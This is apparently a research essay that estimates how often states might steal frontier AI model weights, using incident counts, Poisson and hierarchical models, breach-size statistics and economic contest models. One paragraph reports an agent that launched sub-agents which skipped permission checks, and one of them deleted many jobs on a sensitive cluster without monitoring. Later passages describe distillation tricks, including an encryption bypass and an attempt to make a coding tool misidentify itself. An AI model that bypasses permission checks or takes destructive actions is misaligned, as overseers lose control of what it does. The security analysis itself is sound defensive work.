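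The count should also exclude invited break-ins and distillation. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes a break-in to ChatGPT in September 2026 that was part of a bug-hunting programme. It is evidence that a way in existed, but the testers were invited. Distillation doesn't involve a break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation. One such campaign used a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable or Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

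Many of these details come from Anthropic. A developer with no published incidents may just publish less, so comparing developers by their number of known incidents would penalise Anthropic for its disclosures. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

### How well developers protect their weights

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the assessments. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state such as China. Neuberger, who has since left government, said that the companies could do much more and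 that the law should require it.

Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is a fair criticism of the rating's precision. Outsiders can miss good controls that a company keeps secret, but they can also miss lapses like the one described in the August risk report. An employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. No automated monitoring covered this activity. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions, and an intruder who only copied files might have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

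According to the risk report, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws. The insider exclusion could cover many people if it includes staff at the cloud companies where the weights are stored.

The second exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The hackers who broke into Google and RSA used previously unknown software flaws, but those who broke into NXP used old passwords, and those who broke into Microsoft in 2023 guessed one. A developer that reliably stopped such simple methods would have prevented some of the most damaging intrusions in this section. Anthropic lists ten controls that should help, including limits on how fast data can leave its network, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and physical security keys for logging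 in. However, the public version of the report removes its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't judge how large the remaining gaps are.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that to close the gap, the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Defence contractors already accept restrictions like these for classified work. If they work, even a complete count of intrusions into the contractors' classified systems would understate the risk to an AI developer without such restrictions.

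## Estimating a rare rate from sparse and incomplete data

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This absence still limits how high the rate can be, because a high enough rate would probably have produced a public case by now.

### What an empty record rules out

If thefts occur at a constant rate λ per firm-year, the chance of none in n firm-years is exp(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3, so if no thefts are observed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Five AI developers observed for four years without a theft give 20 firm-years (the actual record is about 19) and an upper limit of 3/20, or 0.15 thefts per firm-year.

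This limit assumes that the public would have heard of every theft. Let d be the *observation probability*, the chance that a theft becomes publicly known and is correctly attributed. Known thefts then arrive at the rate λd, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). If d is 0.3, the limit rises to 0.5 a year. At that rate the five developers would have suffered an average of ten thefts between them over the four years, with a 5 per cent chance that the public knew of none.

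A d of 0.3 is also optimistic. The evidence on detection and disclosure supports a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.3, with a central value of 0.1, which puts the upper limit at 1.5 thefts per firm-year. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, so the empty record rules out very little. It also does little to distinguish between more plausible rates. With d at 0.1, the chance of an empty record is 90 per cent if the true rate is 0.05 and 55 per cent if it is 0.3, so an empty record is only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate.

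### Combining a count with the chance of observing it

When a group of firms has some known intrusions, an analyst can estimate the rate with the *gamma–Poisson model*. If intrusions occur at rate λ and each has the same chance d of becoming known, the number of known intrusions k follows a Poisson distribution with mean λnd. The probability of the observed count, as a function of λ, is proportional to

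λ^k × exp(−λnd).

The analyst multiplies this by a *prior*, which describes what they believed about λ before seeing the count. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, proportional to λ^(−1/2), which adds only about as much information as half an event. The product is a gamma distribution,

λ ~ Gamma(k + 0.5, nd), with mean (k + 0.5)/(nd).

Suppose a group has eight known intrusions in 200 firm-years, and d is 0.4. The mean is 8.5/80, or 0.106 intrusions per firm-year, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.047 to 0.189. At the mean rate, a firm has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one intrusion in five years, which is close to the 40 per cent given by averaging that chance over the whole distribution. The chance is 21 per cent at the low end of the interval and 61 per cent at the high end.

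The 25 large American technology firms on the fixed list also had eight known state intrusions, but over 245 firm-years. The table shows the same calculation for these firms with different values of d.

| Observation probability d | Mean rate per firm-year | 95% interval | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the public hears of everything) | 0.035 | 0.015 to 0.062 | 3% | 16% |
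| 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.039 to 0.154 | 8% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.21 | 11% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.62 | 29% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.1 | 69% | Over 99% |

Each interval accounts for chance variation in the count but treats d as known. The intervals for d = 0.3 and d = 0.03 don't overlap, so the choice of d matters more than whether we happened to see eight cases rather than six or ten.

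### Why more cases don't settle the answer

The count depends on λ and d only through their product. A rate of 0.1 with a third of intrusions becoming known predicts the same data as a rate of 1 with a thirtieth becoming known. λ and d are therefore not separately *identifiable*.

Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow the interval for a given d, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about d itself. If researchers followed ten times as many firms and found 80 known intrusions in 2,450 firm-years, the interval for d = 0.1 would shrink from 0.15–0.62 to 0.26–0.40. But if d could be anything from 0.03 to 0.3, the mean rate could still be anything from 0.11 to 1.1.

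The estimate therefore depends mostly on the analyst's beliefs about d, and low values have a disproportionate effect because the formula divides by d. An analyst who considers 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely gets an average rate of 0.54 per firm-year, and about 70 per cent of that average comes from the possibility that d is 0.03. Averaging the three values of d before dividing gives only 0.24. Two analysts with the same data and beliefs could therefore publish different figures, so it is better to report the rate for each value of d than one average.

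Separating the two quantities requires a different kind of evidence, such as a list of intrusions that doesn't depend on disclosure. The closest example is the Senate inquiry into military transport contractors. Its rate of about 0.25 per firm-year falls between the table's estimates for d = 0.3 and d = 0.1, and including undetected intrusions would move it towards the d = 0.1 estimate or past it. This is a loose check because transport contractors in 2012 were not large technology firms, but it makes the top row's rate of 0.035 look much too low.

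### Borrowing from several reference classes

The 25 firms belong to five classes, two of which have no known intrusions. Estimating each class separately gives chipmakers a rate of zero, which is implausible. Merging the classes assumes that chipmakers and telecoms operators face the same risk. As a compromise, a *hierarchical model* gives each class its own rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution. The data from every class help to estimate that distribution, which then pulls each class's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for classes with little data.

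There is good evidence that firms' rates differ. In the Advisen database, Shevchenko and colleagues found that almost 3 per cent of the 49,496 affected organisations, well over a thousand, had more than ten cyber events in 13 years. The average was 2.7 events each, so if all of them had faced the same rate, only about three would have had so many. Size accounts for some of the differences. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the frequency of large breaches rises with a firm's market value to the power 0.6, so a firm worth ten times as much has about four times as many. Both results cover mostly ordinary crime and accidents, but states probably also target some firms more often than others.

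If the common distribution is Gamma(a, b), the estimated rate for a class with k known intrusions in n firm-years is (a + k)/(b + n). A rough fit to the five classes gives a = 3 and b = 92, which is equivalent to adding three intrusions and 92 firm-years to each class's data. The resulting estimates are rates of known intrusions, before any correction for d.

| Class | Known intrusions | Firm-years | Rate from the class alone | Pooled rate |
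|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Cloud and software | 3 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Security vendors | 2 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Defence contractors | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Telecoms operators | 3 | 45 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| AI developers | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0.027 |

The last row adds AI developers as a sixth class with a count of zero, because no developer or government has publicly blamed a state for a foothold at one. (Google is in two classes, so the table slightly overstates the amount of evidence.) With d at 0.1, the pooled estimate for AI developers is 0.27 footholds per firm-year, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.65. Without the other classes, the Jeffreys prior gives almost the same mean, 0.26, but the interval runs from practically zero to 1.3. Pooling here mostly narrows the interval, making a negligible rate much less credible.

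The narrowing is justified only if AI developers resemble the other classes closely enough to share a distribution with them. If states want model weights far more than anything these firms held between 2015 and 2024, the common distribution is the wrong starting point, and the table would not show this.

Five classes are also too few to measure how much rates differ between classes. If all five rates were equal, chance would still produce counts at least this uneven roughly one time in five. The estimated rate for chipmakers would be about 0.031 if an analyst assumed nearly equal rates and about 0.008 if the analyst assumed very different ones.

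The simple version also assumes the same observation probability, d, for every class, which is unlikely to be right for defence contractors. If d is 0.1 for them, the pooled estimate of their true rate is 0.21 per firm-year. If their greater secrecy lowers d to 0.02, the estimate rises to 0.29. The analyst can allow for such differences by supplying a separate d for each class.

### Intrusions that come in campaigns

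The models so far treat every intrusion as a separate event, but a single operation can reach many firms at once, as the SolarWinds hack did. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the figure of 18,000 organisations counts customers who downloaded an infected version of its software. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the malicious code couldn't contact the hackers. A sample of internet address look-ups suggested that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the hackers' control server. The company concluded that the hackers used the code to break into fewer than 100 customers.

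SolarWinds had an obvious interest in reporting a low number, but the US government's count was similar. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported a White House count of at least nine agencies and about 100 companies. Early reports had put the total above 250, according to SecurityWeek, and Nevo's figure of a little over 200 lies in between. By the government's count, the hackers exploited about 0.6 per cent of the organisations they could have reached. MeriTalk reported that Neuberger, who announced the count, also stressed that the potential access was far greater. That matters for forecasting because the hackers could have chosen different victims from the same 18,000.

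When intrusions are clustered, a period without any is much weaker evidence that the rate is low. If 1,000 firms suffer an average of ten intrusions a year in total, and the intrusions are independent, a year with none is almost impossible. If the intrusions all come from campaigns that each hit 100 firms and occur on average once every ten years, the average is the same, but about nine years in ten have no intrusions, and an analyst who watches for five years has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none.

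The eight intrusions in the fixed list came from only five operations. Salt Typhoon accounts for all three telecoms cases, so the telecoms operators' pooled rate, the highest of the six, depends on a single campaign. The SolarWinds hackers account for the FireEye intrusion and one of Microsoft's. A standard adjustment for clustering divides the sum of the squared cluster sizes by the number of cases, (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 2, so the eight cases carry about as much information as four independent ones. With d at 0.1, the mean rate stays close to 0.35, but the interval widens from 0.15–0.62 to 0.11–0.78.

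Studies of ordinary breaches find the same extra variation. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that the number of US breaches made public each day was far from the Poisson distribution expected if breaches were independent and the rate constant. Differences in rates among organisations and attackers, which the paper suggests as a cause, can't be the whole explanation, because independent Poisson processes with different constant rates still add up to a Poisson total. Something must make breaches more likely to appear together, such as shared attacks or, as the paper also suggests, companies choosing to announce bad news on Fridays and before holidays.

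Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, counted the hacks in each six-month period that exposed more than 10,000 personal records. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but the variance of these counts rose from about twice the mean at the start of 2005 to 3.5 times the mean by late 2017. They point out that a breach at a shared supplier can count as one event or as many dependent ones. According to Avanzi and colleagues, the lists from state attorneys general record each affected business separately. That suits an insurer with many policies to pay out on, but an analyst who treats those entries as independent will be overconfident.

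Discovery is clustered as well. FireEye's investigation exposed the whole SolarWinds operation at once, and without it all the victims might have remained unknown for much longer. If discoveries were independent, the public would almost certainly learn of some of 100 victims even if each had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming known. But if one campaign had entered all five AI developers through a shared supplier, a single missed clue could keep all five intrusions out of the public record.

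### Losses with extreme values

The losses in Advisen's data are too uneven to justify multiplying the chance of an intrusion by the average loss. Across all 4,667 events with a known loss, Shevchenko and colleagues found that the mean was about 160 times the median. The largest 0.5 per cent, or about 23 events, cost roughly as much as all the others combined. The Bybit theft similarly made up a large share of one year's total for stolen cryptocurrency.

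Researchers often describe such data with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is (x/u)^(−α) for any x above a threshold u. A smaller α means a heavier tail. One in 100 events above the threshold is at least ten times the threshold if α is 2, compared with about 43 in 100 if α is 0.37. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless something limits the largest event, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

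A dispute about personal-data breaches shows how hard it is to detect a trend in such data. Wheatley and colleagues (2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to April 2015. They found that large breaches had not become noticeably more frequent but had become larger, with α falling from 0.57 to 0.37. By a formula they cite, an α of 0.37 with no upper limit on breach size would make the largest breach about 1.7 times the size of all the others combined. However, they found an upper limit of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half within five years.

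Edwards and colleagues disagreed about the size of breaches. They fitted 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to September 2015 with a log-normal distribution, which also has a heavy tail but always has a finite mean. Adding a trend didn't improve the fit enough to justify a more complicated model, for either the size or the frequency of breaches. Even in simulations with no trend, the total number of exposed records rose by at least 282 per cent from one year to the next about one time in six.

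The two papers partly studied different things. Only 469 breaches in the Edwards dataset were hacks by outsiders, while 1,412 were accidents such as lost laptops. Wheatley and colleagues returned to the question in 2019, with data up to September 2017, and separated hacks from other breaches. Hacks that exposed more than 10,000 records had become about 8 per cent more frequent each year, and those that exposed more than a million about 19 per cent, while the sizes of other breaches had stayed roughly stable. This is the more persuasive account of hacking, because combining categories can hide a trend in one of them. Edwards and colleagues also found no trend among the largest malicious breaches, but they had only 93 such breaches and grouped hackers with dishonest employees.

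Later disclosures made the estimates in both earlier papers look too low. Edwards and colleagues gave a 16 per cent chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records in the three years from September 2015. In 2016 Yahoo disclosed the theft of data on a billion accounts, and in 2017 it raised the number to three billion, about 15 times the maximum that Wheatley and colleagues had estimated. The theft had taken place in 2013, so the maximum was already too low when they calculated it. An estimate of the largest possible breach can be too low because a larger one has already happened but has not yet been reported.

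Newer work mostly uses *extreme-value theory*, which models only events above a high threshold so the many small ones don't distort the fit. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) combines this with a method that lets the shape of the tail vary between kinds of event. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies of cyber losses that estimate α between 0.6 and 0.7, again too low for a finite mean.

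*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at the number of victims per event. It used a language model to identify more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations, based on insurance claims between 2020 and 2024. Event sizes were consistent with a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare. A log-normal distribution fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to choose between the two.

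The choice between a Pareto and a log-normal distribution matters a lot for rare events, because a log-normal tail falls off faster. Using the Pareto version, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, should happen about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. For an event ten times the size of MOVEit, the model gives a rate of one every 28 years, but a historical catalogue contains nine in 28 years. The two differ partly because most of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and partly because size is measured by victims in the model and by money in the catalogue.

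This result also makes the adjustment for campaigns less reliable. If the number of victims per campaign has such a heavy tail, five campaigns are too few to estimate how clustered intrusions are, and the next campaign could have more victims than all five combined. The interval of 0.11 to 0.78 is therefore probably still too narrow.

### What can still be estimated

The chance that a particular firm suffers at least one intrusion is fairly robust. It doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so heavy tails don't affect it. Clustering across firms makes the rate harder to measure, but the formula 1 − exp(−λt) still holds for a particular firm if campaigns arrive steadily and each has the same chance of hitting it. Repeated intrusions into the same firm lower the chance for a given average rate, but the effect is small on the fixed list. The formula predicts that 27 per cent of firms would have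 a known intrusion in ten years, and six of the 25, or 24 per cent, did.

The chance that a state breaks into at least one firm in a group is less certain, because it depends on whether intrusions are independent. For five developers with a rate of 0.1 a year each, the chance is 39 per cent if intrusions are independent and 9.5 per cent if every campaign hits all five, although the expected number of intrusions is 0.5 in both cases. A regulator worried about any developer losing its weights should therefore give a range. One worried about all of them losing their weights at once shouldn't multiply the individual probabilities, because that assumes independence and could greatly understate the joint risk.

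Comparisons can also be more reliable than the rates themselves. If two classes of firm have the same observation probability, d, it cancels when an analyst divides one rate by the other, so the pooled rate for cloud and software companies is about twice that for chipmakers whether d is 0.03 or 0.3. Rates from different periods can be compared in the same way if detection and disclosure stay the same, which they didn't during the pandemic.

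Estimates of the average loss and the worst case depend on the size of the few largest events, so they are much less reliable than estimates of the median loss or of the chance that a loss exceeds an amount that many past cases have exceeded. The lack of a reliable average matters less to a developer that mainly fears a single theft of its weights.

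## How state targeting grows with the value of AI models

The pooled estimate for AI developers draws mostly on what happened to other large technology firms between 2015 and 2024. Using it as a forecast assumes that states will want future models about as much as they wanted those firms' source code and call records, which is doubtful. The best models become more capable every few months, and state hackers began targeting vaccine research within weeks of it becoming valuable. A forecast must therefore account for how *targeting intensity*, the effort states direct at a firm, grows with the value of what the firm holds.

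### More states, more attempts and more effort

When a prize becomes more valuable, more states may try to steal it, each may try more often, and each may spend more on an attempt. If S states make m attempts a year each, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the yearly rate of theft is

λ = S × m × p.

If two states each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the average is 0.2 thefts a year. Doubling the number of states, the attempts per state and the chance of success raises the average to 1.6, and the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 18 to 80 per cent.

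Neither the number of states targeting AI developers nor the number of attempts can grow indefinitely. Few governments have hackers who can break into a well-defended company, and once several of them probe a firm every week, another probe adds little risk. Nobody has published how many serious attempts the leading AI developers face. If states already attack them constantly, only the effort behind each attempt can grow much.

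States have a lot of room to increase their effort. RAND describes top-priority operations that can cost up to $1 billion, 100 times as much as a standard operation by a leading state service. These operations can also draw on legal cover, intercepted communications, infrastructure the state has built over decades, and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

A state can afford few operations on this scale. RAND puts the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at $3.7 billion or more, so one billion-dollar operation could use over a quarter of it. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million on all its hacking. A developer that became a top priority might therefore face one or two very large operations, which would add little to a count of attempts.

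Budgets may overstate how hard it is for states to increase their effort, though. According to RAND, states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them much less than its full price. A state can also recruit a developer's employees. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with sensitive access at the leading US developer leak to China, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. With Dean's staff numbers, that is an increase from about five people to 20. Dean bases the starting figure loosely on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. That was a secret wartime programme, so the figure is little better than a guess for a private company.

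### A power law

The simplest way to connect value to the rate is a power law,

λ = λ₀(V/V₀)^ε,

where λ₀ is the rate when the prize is worth V₀, and V is its new value. The exponent ε is an *elasticity*, which measures how strongly the rate responds to value. If ε is 0, states don't respond at all. If it is 1, a prize worth ten times as much attracts ten times as many successful thefts. The table starts from an invented rate of 0.1 a year.

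| ε | Rate if value rises tenfold | Chance in one year | Rate if value rises a hundredfold | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 10 | Over 99% |

The forecast depends almost entirely on ε, and there is very little evidence about how large ε is. Wheatley and colleagues' exponent of 0.6 comes from comparing firms of different market value, and mostly covers ordinary crime and accidents. It doesn't show what happens when one firm's technology becomes more attractive to states. The pandemic is an example of that, but nobody measured how much the value of vaccine research rose or how many more break-ins followed.

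The large cryptocurrency exchanges show how uncertain an estimate from so few cases would be. North Korea had one known success against them in 80 firm-years up to 2024 and four in the next 38, so the rate rose about eightfold. If the money a thief could reach at each exchange had doubled between the two periods (an invented figure), the best estimate of ε would be 3.1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 8.7. Across that interval, the effect of doubling the value ranges from a slight fall in the rate to a roughly 400-fold rise.

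ε is also unlikely to stay constant. It is the sum of three elasticities, one each for the number of states, the attempts per state and the chance of success. The first two should be close to zero for a developer that states already attack constantly, and the third must shrink as the chance of success approaches 100 per cent.

V is also hard to measure. Training costs and revenue are easy to find, but a state that steals a model gains only the difference between that model and the best one it could otherwise use. If the state's own models improve as quickly as American ones, a new American model may be no more worth stealing than the last, even if it is much more capable.

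### Contests between attackers and defenders

The power law leaves out the defender. A *contest model* includes both sides by making the chance of success

p = a / (a + d),

where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's. If they are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling a raises the chance to 67 per cent, and doubling d as well brings it back to 50. Economists call this a Tullock function. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends it for cybersecurity investment problems in which each side can win part of the prize. A theft of weights is closer to all or nothing, so it makes more sense to read the fraction as a probability, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) does.

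*Contest Dynamics* also raises both sides' efforts to a power γ, which sets how much an advantage in resources matters. Suppose a standard operation has a 1 per cent chance of stealing a developer's weights, and the state then spends 100 times as much. The chance rises to 9 per cent if γ is 0.5, 50 per cent if it is 1 and 99 per cent if it is 2. If γ is 1 and the developer also increases its own effort tenfold, the chance rises only to 9 per cent.

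Participants consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at frontier AI companies was lagging behind the strategic value of their model weights. If they are right, p could rise because a is growing faster than d.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a more concrete reason to use a ratio. In its model, an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw. If the attacker's rate of discovery is two a year and the defender's is six, the attacker wins 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 per cent, of the time. Doubling the attacker's rate raises this to 40 per cent.

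The model assumes that the attacker can see how much the defender has invested before choosing its own effort, but a state could see this only partly. It also assumes that the defender's loss is proportional to how long the intruder stays inside. That fits a spy reading emails, but most of the harm from stealing weights is done once the copy is complete.

*Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) compares the ratio model with another plausible one, which multiplies the attack's efficiency by a factor for how often the defence fails. If the defence fails only 5 per cent of the time, the attacker can never succeed more than 5 per cent of the time, whatever it spends, whereas in the ratio model enough spending eventually defeats any defence. RAND's experts disagreed in a similar way about whether anything could stop a top-priority operation, and no public data on state operations could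 settle the question.

These models take the attacker's effort as given or let it respond to the defence, but the value of the target should also affect it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) assumes a rational attacker who weighs the expected gain against the cost. The attacker never spends more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what the gain could justify, and doesn't attack at all if the system is too secure for an attack to be profitable.

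Suppose each $1 million a state spends gives it an independent 0.5 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights. An attack is worthwhile only if the weights are worth more than $200 million to that state. If they are worth $100 million, the state does not attack. If they are worth $400 million, it spends about $140 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success, and at $2 billion it spends about $460 million and has a 90 per cent chance. The risk therefore rises sharply once the value passes the threshold and then levels off, a pattern that no single ε can describe. An absence of attacks while the value was below the threshold would be useless for forecasting the risk above it.

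Real governments don't calculate this neatly. A spy agency may have a fixed budget to use up, or want a success to report to its superiors. But the threshold helps explain how a developer could go from one serious adversary to several, since a smaller state may decide that the current model's weights aren't worth the cost of stealing but the next model's are.

Stronger defences can also lead an attacker to invest more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI works partly by eroding the defender's, so the attacker gains more from each extra dollar when the defender has deployed more. The defender may still end up safer, but by less than if the attacker didn't react.

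### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A state has less reason to steal a model if its companies can get much of the benefit in other ways, most prominently through distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

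According to the agencies, the companies reach American models through proxies called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. If a developer blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The companies try to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, and they check whether the developer is deliberately degrading the output. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

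The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged several campaigns into one list. Either way, the list is poor evidence of what DeepSeek used to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

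The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. But five months earlier, Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said distillation was unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but can't reproduce a whole model.

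Toner relied on public information, and the agencies may have secret evidence. But their published argument infers the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how far the companies would have got without it. Toner's view is more convincing on the public evidence. The White House also seems to accept that the copies are imperfect. In April its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but said that they couldn't replicate the American models' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

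Distillation is still attractive because it is cheap and failed attempts carry little penalty. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign that had grown to 15,000 suspicious users before OpenAI stopped it in July. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but published no evidence. The main penalty was that OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the flaw.

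The agencies want developers to detect distillation campaigns, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. If these measures work, they could give a state more reason to steal the weights, because its companies could no longer learn from a rival's answers. A fall in distillation might therefore precede a rise in break-ins.

### Other reasons not to steal

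Anyone can download a model that is only slightly worse than the best. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley in June by matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a leading model's weights add little if downloadable models are only a couple of months behind.

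But even a short delay matters when progress is fast. If models improve twice as quickly, the same two-month lead represents twice as much improvement. The lead could also grow. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but if it is right, a lead that long would make stolen weights worth far more than a lead of a few months would. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of an AI race, also links the benefit of copying to the size of the gap. Its follower learns from the leader only while it is behind, so a country that overtakes has nothing left to copy.

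A shortage of computing power can both discourage and encourage the theft of AI models. Banerjee argues that a country like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. But Manifold's forecasting question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* points out that scarce chips can be a reason to steal. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and a country that skipped the training could use the few it has to run copies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A shortage therefore limits how widely a thief can use a model, but hacking or weapons research may need only a modest number of copies.

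A state that steals an American model also risks being publicly exposed, which Banerjee thinks would harm it diplomatically. A developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and the suspected copy responded the same way. This test works only if the thief lets outsiders use the copy, so it deters states from releasing a stolen model more than from stealing one.

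A discovered theft might also lead developers to tighten their security, which could leave a state with only "one chance", though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it had many. A state that believed it had only one chance would have good reason to wait for a better model. i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor, seems to have kept dormant access to some networks in case a buyer turned up. If a state is doing the same at an AI developer, the current absence of thefts is weak evidence about the year it decides to act.

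### What makes theft more attractive

Waiting makes particular sense because the most valuable models may be ones the public can't use. Nobody outside a developer can distil or download an unreleased model, which rules out the usual alternatives to theft. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between AI firms that observe each other's new capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rivals respond. A rival state that suspects such a hidden lead would have a strong reason to look inside the firm's network.

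The lead matters most if the model can speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes research five times as fast. A country six months behind could use a stolen copy to do in about five weeks the research that used to take it six months. It wouldn't necessarily catch up, because the developer would have the same advantage. Without the copy, it would fall further behind each month by about four months of research at the old pace. A government might then accept costs and diplomatic risks that wouldn't make sense for stealing a chatbot.

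Toner warned that researchers and chief executives widely expect this kind of acceleration, and that companies increasingly use unreleased models for their own work. Outsiders know little about how well these models perform. A state may therefore overestimate or underestimate what it would gain, and its hackers will act on that estimate.

A model's discoveries can also be worth stealing, for example if an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and its developer keeps the method secret.

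An intelligence agency could find such a method more useful than the model that found it. The method might help the agency read messages it has already recorded, and storing it doesn't require a large cluster of AI chips. A mathematical argument can also fit in a short document, so it could leak without a large transfer of data, like the research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied. The limits on outgoing traffic that help to protect weights would therefore do little to protect the method.

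Such a secret would lose value as networks moved to unaffected standards, so a state that wanted it would have a reason to try to steal it soon, even if it preferred to wait before stealing weights.

### Published forecasts of weight theft

No theft has been confirmed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also noted, so forecasters have no past cases to test their forecasts against. The forecasts also cover different events, some of which don't involve a state. A second Manifold question covers theft through any cyberattack on Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, as long as the company discloses it. A question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, concerns only whether OpenAI lost any model weights in a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and it doesn't mention a government.

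| Forecast | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, scenario | April 2025 | China steals the leading US model's weights | Early 2027 | No probability given |
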